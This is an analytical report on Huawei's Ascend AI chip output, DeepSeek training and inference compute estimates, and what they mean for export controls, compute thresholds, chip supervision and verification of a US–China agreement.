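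Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's lead in peak speed per chip to grow from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold in 2027, apparently assuming that the 950 would still be Huawei's best chip. If the 960DT arrives on time and is twice as fast as the 950, the lead will be about 9-fold.

An earlier launch doesn't increase the supply of memory, however. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) describes a system of 4,096 chips with up to 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops) in FP8 and a petabyte of HBM. Each chip has about 2 petaflops and 250 gigabytes, or 8 teraflops per gigabyte, compared with more than 10 for the 96-gigabyte 950DT. With a fixed supply of HBM, Huawei would get almost a quarter less computing power by making 960s instead of 950DTs. Huawei has admitted that it could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap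 forward again* (2026).

Some announced systems are larger than the supply allows. Huawei has presented a cluster of more than 500,000 Ascend 950 chips, while Epoch AI estimates total 2026 production of the 950DT at 320,000.

### Other estimates and other makers

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Huawei 910C chips. They expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips unless it got more foreign HBM. Their HBM estimate is close to Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM, but the two aren't independent, because both rely on SemiAnalysis's data about CXMT. The totals differ mainly because of the 950PR.

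Epoch AI's total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. An earlier Bloomberg report said Huawei planned to make 600,000 of the 910C model alone. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* calls that report unconfirmed.

Huawei's expected revenue provides a rough check on the production estimate. The company reportedly expects $12 billion from AI chips, which would be $8,000 per chip if it sold 1.5 million. If a 950DT sells for $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, 320,000 of them would bring in $6.4 billion and leave less than $5,000 for each of the other chips, which seems low. Huawei may be keeping many chips for its own cloud, many of the 950DTs may ship only in 2027, or the production estimate may be too high.

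Cambricon is the most important of the other makers. Its target of 500,000 AI chips in 2026 depends on how much capacity SMIC gives it and on its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Tom's Hardware (*Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*). Epoch AI assumes that Huawei takes three quarters of CXMT's HBM and everything XMC makes. That would leave Cambricon, Biren, Baidu, Alibaba and others with enough for only about 70,000 chips in total, at 96 gigabytes each. Cambricon could hardly reach 500,000 without foreign HBM, slower memory or a much larger share of Chinese HBM.

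Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestically produced AI computing power. On that basis, Chinese makers together supply around 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 5% of Nvidia's output.

Huawei and Cambricon can hold a large share of China's AI chip market and still supply little computing power, because Nvidia now sells so little there. Huawei claims that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) reports that both companies are likely to gain more market share.

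### What the H100-equivalent leaves out

The unit measures only peak arithmetic, not memory bandwidth, software or the network between chips. The 950PR and the 950DT therefore have the same value, although the 950DT has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth and is far better at decode. The 910C has a higher value than either.

Epoch AI expects Ascend chips to achieve less in practice than their ratings in this unit, because Huawei's software is immature. In DeepSeek's operating figures from December, the 950DT came closer to its Nvidia rival than peak speeds would predict, which is evidence against that expectation, at least for one carefully tuned model. A company with less well-tuned software may well get less from the chips than their ratings. Even if every Ascend chip were worth twice its rating, Huawei's output would still be less than 8% of Nvidia's.

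The comparison also uses Nvidia's worldwide sales and covers only one year. Chinese labs still have Nvidia chips from earlier years and rent others abroad.

### Enough chips to train V4-Pro

A small share of this supply would be enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The usual rule of six operations per active parameter and token gives:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

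At 30% of a peak speed of 1 petaflop each, 10,000 chips would perform 3 × 10^18 operations per second and finish a workload of about 10^25 operations in about 37 days. Ten thousand 950DTs would be about 3% of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, and about 22% more than the 8,192 chips in Huawei's largest Ascend 950 supernode.

The result depends heavily on utilisation:

| Share of peak speed used | Days on 10,000 chips |
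|---|---|
| 10% | 112 |
| 20% | 56 |
| 30% | 37 |
| 40% | 28 |

Huawei reached 30% with Pangu Ultra MoE, but on an older chip and in 16-bit arithmetic. The calculation assumes that the 950 can also reach 30% in FP8. If the whole run had to use 16-bit arithmetic, it would take about twice as long. The rule leaves out the attention calculations, which grow with the length of the text, and the time lost to chip failures.

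A training run of this size doesn't produce the best model in the world. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning trailed the leading closed models by about three to six months. A run ten times as large would need 100,000 chips, almost a third of the 950DTs made in 2026, for the same 37 days.

### Experiments and users need far more

A lab needs computing power for more than the final pre-training run. Developers first test ideas on smaller models, and 200 experiments that each used 1% of the final run's computation would together use twice as much as that run. Post-training requires additional computation. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from their scores. It then trained a single model to imitate the specialists.

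Serving users takes the most chips. DeepSeek wants 160,000 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia for inference and has no current plan to train on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). In a year, those chips would provide about 156 times as many chip-days as the V4-Pro training run used. They amount to half of Epoch AI's estimate of 950DT production in 2026, and Сизов reports that Huawei may need more than a year to deliver them.

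DeepSeek's published speeds allow a rough estimate of how many AI agents such a data centre could serve. If half the chips handle prefill, at 26,030 new tokens per second each, and an average request has 2,760 tokens that aren't in the cache, the centre can accept about 750,000 requests per second. That would support 7.5 million agents at once if each sent a request every ten seconds. This best case assumes that every chip is fully loaded, the cache hit rate stays the same and decode capacity keeps up. It also assumes that the agents run on the small V4.1-Flash. V4-Pro uses about six times as many parameters to read each token, which would reduce the number of agents to little more than a million. China could therefore have enough of its own chips to train several models like V4-Pro, but too few to give most of its office workers an agent that runs all day.

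### How far software can stretch the chips

Better software can multiply the work done by the same number of chips. The engineers who post-trained V4-Pro in Shenzhen raised utilisation from 11.67% to 34.22%, which is like having 2.9 times as many chips. The gains can be even larger in inference. On the same Nvidia GB300 rack, Epoch AI cites 1,920 tokens per second per GPU with one serving framework and 9,228 with another, at the same speed for each user.

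Better models also save computation. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the model's base version matches the base version of V4-Pro in DeepSeek's own tests, with at most 16 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion. DeepSeek attributes this partly to better training data. If the model were trained on the same 33 trillion tokens as V4-Pro, training would take a third of the computation.

Higher utilisation and a smaller model each reduce training time, and the savings multiply. Training V4-Pro on 10,000 chips would take 96 days at 11.67% utilisation, while training a model of V4.1-Flash's size on the same number of chips would take 11 days at 34.22%.

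Tuning can at most triple the output of a cluster that already uses 34% of its peak speed, and in practice will gain much less. The gains from more efficient models have no such fixed limit, but DeepSeek publishes its designs, so anyone can use them to get more work from any chips, including Nvidia's.

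## What this means for compute-based governance

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for compute-based governance. It argues that governments can control computing power more easily than data or algorithms, for four reasons. Large AI data centres are easy to detect because they use a lot of space and electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply chips to a particular buyer, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and calculate what they can do. Finally, only a few companies could make the best chips. Nvidia designed most of them, TSMC made them in Taiwan, and TSMC relied on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML.

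Ascend chips are as easy to count as Nvidia's, and clusters of them use more electricity for the same work. But the US and its allies had legal authority over every important company in the 2024 supply chain, while Beijing has that authority over Huawei and most of its suppliers. How much this matters depends on whether the goal is to deny chips to a rival, regulate models by the size of their training run, supervise what people do with chips, or verify an international agreement.

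### Denying chips

Under US export controls, a seller needs a licence, and BIS can refuse to grant one. The rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology, so they apply to TSMC as well as Nvidia. Refusing a licence works only if the buyer can't get comparable chips elsewhere. Chinese labs can now get them from Huawei, which makes the Ascend line, although Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's by computing power.

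The US can still restrict what Huawei needs to make chips, above all HBM and chipmaking tools. Patel and colleagues describe how delays and gaps in the controls have let China buy large quantities of both. BIS announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but gave sellers until the end of the month to comply, and in that time Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China. At eight stacks each, that was enough for 875,000 910Cs, before losses to faulty packaging. When the US restricts a chipmaking tool, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, and Chinese factories use the delay to order years' worth of equipment. In late 2025 ASML could still sell China an older scanner capable of making 7-nanometre chips.

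Patel and colleagues wanted the US to add CXMT, China's main maker of HBM, to the Entity List, which names companies that Americans may not supply without a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding CXMT, DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but that as of June the Trump administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A listing could slow CXMT's conversion to HBM, because the company buys foreign tools. But DeepSeek already has trouble buying American chips, and a listing wouldn't stop anyone from downloading its models.

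Denying China chips can no longer prevent a Chinese lab from training a model of V4-Pro's size, since a few per cent of one year's output of 950DT chips would be enough. It can still limit how many such training runs Chinese labs attempt, how many experiments they do beforehand and how many people can use the resulting models.

### Training-compute thresholds

Some laws treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a sign that it may be dangerous. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on the most powerful models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the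 threshold at 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

A threshold counts operations on any make of chip, so a lab gains nothing on paper by moving to Ascend. With the usual rule of six operations per active parameter and token, three Chinese designs compare as follows:

| Model | Training operations | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra | 1.07 × 10^25 | 107% | 11% |
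| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pre-training only | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% | 10% |
| A model of V4.1-Flash's size, trained on as much text as V4-Pro | at most 3.2 × 10^24 | 32% | 3% |

By a rule-of-thumb estimate, V4-Pro's pre-training compute is 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But the estimate leaves out the attention calculations, and the AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. With the specialist models that DeepSeek trained for V4, the total is almost certainly above 10^25 FLOP, though it is far below 10^26.

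The last row is a bigger problem for regulators. V4.1-Flash's base version matched V4-Pro's in DeepSeek's own tests. If DeepSeek trained the two on similar amounts of text, it had a model at the EU compute threshold and, five months later, one about as capable that was well below it.

American labs have made similar progress. According to 机器之心's report on *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. This is because better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains than larger training runs have. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10^26 operations. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since labs also need it for experiments,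 synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

A compute threshold applies to a single training run, while export controls on chips limit the compute Chinese labs have for all their work. Kaplan's figures therefore weaken the case for thresholds much more than the case for export controls.

Lowering a threshold would bring more of the efficient models under the law. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the threshold for large developers to be lowered from 10^26 to 10^25. But hardware also keeps getting cheaper, and a low threshold eventually covers models that are no longer remarkable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission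 to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons that many models were probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less computation. He said the threshold should change over time and be supplemented by benchmarks. The EU's AI Office can already designate a model based on its capabilities.

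#### Checking a developer's figures

Regulators also need a way to check what developers report. If a lab trains in an American company's cloud, the US government can ask the company how many chips the lab used and for how long. It can't ask that of a Chinese data centre that uses Ascend chips. DeepSeek publishes its parameter and token counts, which anyone can use to estimate training compute, but it could stop publishing them. When developers withhold these details, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. These estimates would tend to overstate the compute used by models that score well after unusually little training, which are the models that worry regulators.

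Regulators could instead set limits on measured capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower pretraining loss than its o3 (0.876 versus 0.902, where lower is better), but it scores 137 on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

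Open weights make capability tests easier. A regulator in Brussels can download V4-Pro and test it on its own machines without asking DeepSeek or knowing which chips trained it. But by the time the regulator can download the model, everyone else can too.

### Supervising chips and cloud services

A government can also let a buyer have chips and then watch where they go or what they do. One method checks a chip's location by timing its replies:

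1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, which proves that the reply comes from that chip.
4. The server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance.

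Suppose an exporter sold a chip to a data centre in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore receives the chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request. The chip is at most 400 kilometres from the server. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. Nobody can fake a fast reply without extracting the chip's key, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip has been moved, since network congestion can also cause delays.

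The version of the Chip Security Act that US senators introduced in May 2025 called for location checks on exported advanced chips. Congress can require Nvidia to add these checks but has no practical way to make Huawei do the same, and requiring them on Nvidia's chips may push buyers towards Huawei's Ascend chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions.

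Cloud companies can do similar work by identifying their customers and recording how many chips each one rents. BIS's rules of January and November 2026 take this approach. An Ascend 950 has about 8,000 TPP (1,000 teraflops at 8 bits), so 1,500 of them reach the November rule's threshold of 12 million. If Huawei installs them in its own data centre, no US exporter is involved and nobody has to apply to BIS.

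#### US guidance on using Ascend chips

The US has tried to extend its authority to Ascend chips themselves. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on Chinese advanced chips that named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology and without the necessary licence, so anyone who bought, moved or used one might be breaking US law. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated the rules, then removed those words and presented the guidance as a warning about risk. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the measure might be breaking Chinese law.

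The Ascend 950 is newer than the guidance, but the same reasoning would apply because the chip exceeds the 4,800 TPP limit in the main US chip rule. In practice, the threat deters only companies with something to lose in the US. A Singapore bank with a New York branch will probably avoid Ascend chips, but DeepSeek and China Mobile have no reason to.

Foreign customers could also rent Ascend 950s from Huawei's cloud division. Renting avoids buying and shipping the chips, but the guidance also warned about using them, so it may not remove the legal risk. American regulators would find such a service harder to supervise than a foreign data centre full of Nvidia chips, because one Chinese company would both make the chips and run the cloud. Huawei's shortage of chips at home limits how much capacity it can offer abroad, at least in 2026.

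### Downloadable weights and control over use

With a closed model, the developer is the main supervisor. It runs the model on its own servers, sees the requests, and can refuse them or close an account. Once a lab publishes the weights, users can run the model elsewhere, and the developer can't see how they use it or withdraw it. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

If a user rents chips, the owner of the chips can still intervene. Users with their own server don't face this check, and the server can be small. Four AMD MI250 cards, released in 2021, have served V4-Flash to 64 users at a time. That is enough to run dozens of AI agents for fraud or hacking, but far too few chips for any rule about large data centres to apply.

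Open weights weaken control over how models are used wherever chips are available, and Nvidia and AMD have sold millions of suitable ones. Ascend chips matter mainly where US rules restrict the supply of other chips. Supervision can still limit scale to some extent, because an operation with a million agents needs a large data centre, and the data centre's owner or power company would notice.

The October 2026 restriction on DeepSeek is an example of a government controlling use through its own purchasing. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. The order also covers products that other companies developed with DeepSeek's. The department issued it on 24 July under a 2018 law on supply-chain security but did not publish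 it until 20 October, according to *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (EconoTimes, 2026). The order exempts the agencies' national security systems.

The department's main concern is that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities might access American data. This is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's app, but not to stop a contractor from running the weights on a server in Virginia, although the department also cites possible malware and security flaws. EconoTimes notes that the department does not allege any breach of federal data.

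The order leaves private companies free to use the models. It may be hard to enforce against third-party products, because a supplier can retrain an open model and sell it under another name. An agency would have to rely on what the supplier discloses. The order also doesn't depend on which chips DeepSeek uses, and the department would have the same concerns if DeepSeek served all its customers from Nvidia chips.

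### Verifying an international agreement

Suppose the US and China agreed that neither would use more than a certain number of operations to train a model unless inspectors were present. Each side would declare its chips and data centres. Inspectors would compare these declarations with factory records, visit the declared sites, and use satellite images and electricity data to look for undeclared ones. At the declared sites, they would also have to check what the chips were doing.

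When Nvidia and TSMC supplied almost every advanced chip, the US could have done much of the counting itself, from sales records. For Ascend, the records are in China. Outside estimates are far too rough for the purpose, as a calculation with the Ascend 950 shows. At 30% of its peak speed, one chip performs about 9.5 × 10^21 operations in a year. A secret training run lasting a year would therefore need:

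| Size of the run (operations) | Ascend 950s needed | Share of Huawei's estimated 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | about 1,060 | 0.07% |
| 10^26 | about 10,600 | 0.7% |
| 10^27 | about 106,000 | 7% |

Epoch AI's production estimates for Huawei assume that one 910C package in five fails. If packages for all of Huawei's chips failed at that rate, the company would have to start about 1.9 million to get 1.5 million working ones. By overstating the failure rate by one percentage point, it could hide almost 19,000 chips, more than enough to complete a 10^26 run in a year. Inspectors would therefore have to see the scrapped packages as well as the working ones. They would also have to find the chips Huawei made before the agreement, including the 800,000 it made in 2025.

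A large hidden run would be easier to find because of its size and because China has few chips to spare, so the small supply helps verification for now. If Huawei's output grows tenfold by 2030, a 10^26 FLOP run will need less than a thousandth of the chips Huawei makes in a year.

#### Checking what the chips are doing

An accurate chip count isn't enough to govern training, because a data centre can switch from serving a model to training one. At 30% of peak speed, the 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips that DeepSeek wants for inference in Inner Mongolia could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 24 days.

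To check a declared training run, inspectors could ask the lab to save copies of the weights at regular intervals. They would then repeat the training between two neighbouring copies on trusted hardware and check whether the result matches the second copy. If the lab trained on Ascend chips, a repeat on Nvidia chips would not match exactly, because different makes of chip round and add numbers in different orders, and small differences grow during training. The inspectors would need their own Ascend chips and enough understanding of CANN to trust them.

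Open software would help inspectors, who can read the kernels that DeepSeek and Huawei have published and test whether they give identical results each time. Most of this code is for inference, though, and a lab that wanted to cheat could use private training code at an undeclared site.

#### What efficient training does to an agreement

Anthropic's disclosure led to a short argument on the forum LessWrong about whether agreements of this kind can still work. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for most of them. Its example is Plan A, which proposes that developers publish their algorithmic advances. Plan A treats publication as safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit those advances. If frontier training takes less than 10^26 operations, many more clusters are large enough to do so. Another user replied that secret projects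 are easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause on AI development couldn't last as long.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes there about the scale of AI training, was less alarmed. Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, and the largest ones may still have taken more computation. Nesov calculates that if Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, another lab would still need 10^26 operations to match it. These figures are guesses, but he is right that the relevant measure is the computation needed for the dangerous capability, which may be higher than for a typical new model.

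The same arithmetic is also why an agreement needs a compute limit that falls over time. If training methods become three times as efficient, a limit fixed at 10^26 FLOP permits a model that would previously have needed 3 × 10^26. DeepSeek publishes its designs, which speeds up these improvements for everyone, including a government with a few thousand hidden Ascend chips.

### Whether chip controls hold China back or build up its industry

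Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that the controls were working. They wrote that without the controls, Chinese labs would have had enough computing power to release V4 by then, and China would have been better placed to export AI running on its own chips. They thought Huawei could make 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM. That would equal about 4 million H100s, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 for Huawei's actual output. On these figures, the shortage of HBM has reduced Huawei's output by more than three quarters.

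Epoch AI expects the controls to stay effective until at least 2030, because China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines before then. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China made for it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Critics of the controls argue that they create the demand that pays for Chinese substitutes. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to develop faster. Nvidia had a commercial interest in making this argument, but some evidence supports it. ByteDance planned to spend billions of dollars on Ascend chips after supplies of the H20 stopped. DeepSeek's engineers probably would not have spent months on Ascend kernels if they could have bought as many Blackwell chips as they wanted.

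A substitute can find buyers without matching Nvidia's chips. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A buyer who can get only the 950DT may therefore not be much worse off for decode.

Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing would have built up its own industry anyway. Patel and colleagues recall that China pushed out Google in the 2010s and fostered its own internet companies when the US was not withholding anything. They also cite a $2 billion investment in CXMT by a state fund launched in May 2024. That investment came after the first chip controls, so it isn't evidence of what Beijing would have done without them.

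The H200 is better evidence that relaxing US controls would not necessarily end the demand for Ascend. If most of the 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS has approved for China are H200s, which have the same peak speed as an H100, they would provide about as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026. China has so far let in only a small part of the approved chips, either to protect Huawei's market or to avoid depending on the US.

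The two sides are partly talking about different controls. Restrictions on finished chips send customers to Huawei, while restrictions on memory and tools prevent Huawei from serving them. In 2026 the restrictions on memory and tools have the larger effect, since Huawei can't meet the demand it already has. But the money and experience it gains now could still raise its output towards 2030, so the worst combination for Washington would be strict rules on chips and weak rules on tools. The gaps Patel and colleagues describe are mostly in the rules on tools and memory.

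Hardware controls also don't slow software development for Chinese chips. Chinese engineers have written compilers, communication libraries and kernels for Ascend, and these will remain available even if the US later allows Nvidia to sell all its chips in China. This may be the most lasting drawback of the controls, and estimates of chip production don't include it.

How well the controls work also depends on their purpose. A 25-fold lead in production is a large advantage if the aim is to keep American companies ahead in the number of experiments they can run and agents they can serve. It is much less reassuring if the aim is to prevent any Chinese lab from reaching a particular dangerous capability, because one training run needs such a small share of the chips.

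### Beijing's own means of control

China's chip industry is also highly concentrated, like the American supply chain that Sastry and colleagues described. Huawei, SMIC and CXMT dominate chip design, manufacturing and HBM, so Beijing could require location checks, usage records or licences for large clusters by giving orders to a handful of companies. It also uses import permits to decide who gets Nvidia chips.

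The strongest argument that compute-based governance now needs China's participation is that Washington can't count Huawei's Ascend chips or monitor their use. It can deny China chips without anyone's agreement, but as Huawei supplies more of China's computing power, only Beijing can supervise a growing share of it.

Beijing has the means, but it won't necessarily use them for safety. It wants Chinese companies to adopt AI quickly, and it has pressed DeepSeek to use Ascend for the sake of self-sufficiency. Once weights are public, its authority over chips also has the same limits as Washington's, since it doesn't extend to a copy of V4 on an American server.

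Beijing has begun to control what leaves the country, however. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The main provisions treat different ways of exporting AI very differently:

| Way of exporting AI | Treatment in the draft |
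|---|---|
| Access through an API, website or app | Not covered |
| Technology already public in open-source releases or papers | Not covered |
| Other open-source exports of listed technology | Simplified licence |
| Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad | Simplified licence |
| Deploying a model that contains restricted technology abroad | Covered |

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The draft also lists design technologies for 2.5D and 3D AI chips. Huawei's roadmap depends on this kind of packaging, which places chips side by side or stacks them.

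V4's weights and the Ascend code that DeepSeek had published by October should fall under the exemption for public technology. But a future model that contains a listed technology isn't public until the lab releases it, so the lab may need a simplified licence first. That would let Beijing delay or refuse an open release, which it has not been able to do until now. The API exemption also preserves control over models, because a lab that serves foreigners from its own machines keeps the weights in China and can cut off access later. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from July that the authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

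The simplified licence for computing centres abroad would suit a company such as Huawei that wants to rent out Ascend chips in other countries. A foreign government that relied on such a service would depend on Chinese licences, as Nvidia's customers already depend on American ones.

Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Until the final rules appear, exporters have to register certain technology transfers. The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. It says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves, which also worries the US. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, but neither arrangement gives inspectors access to the other side's chips.
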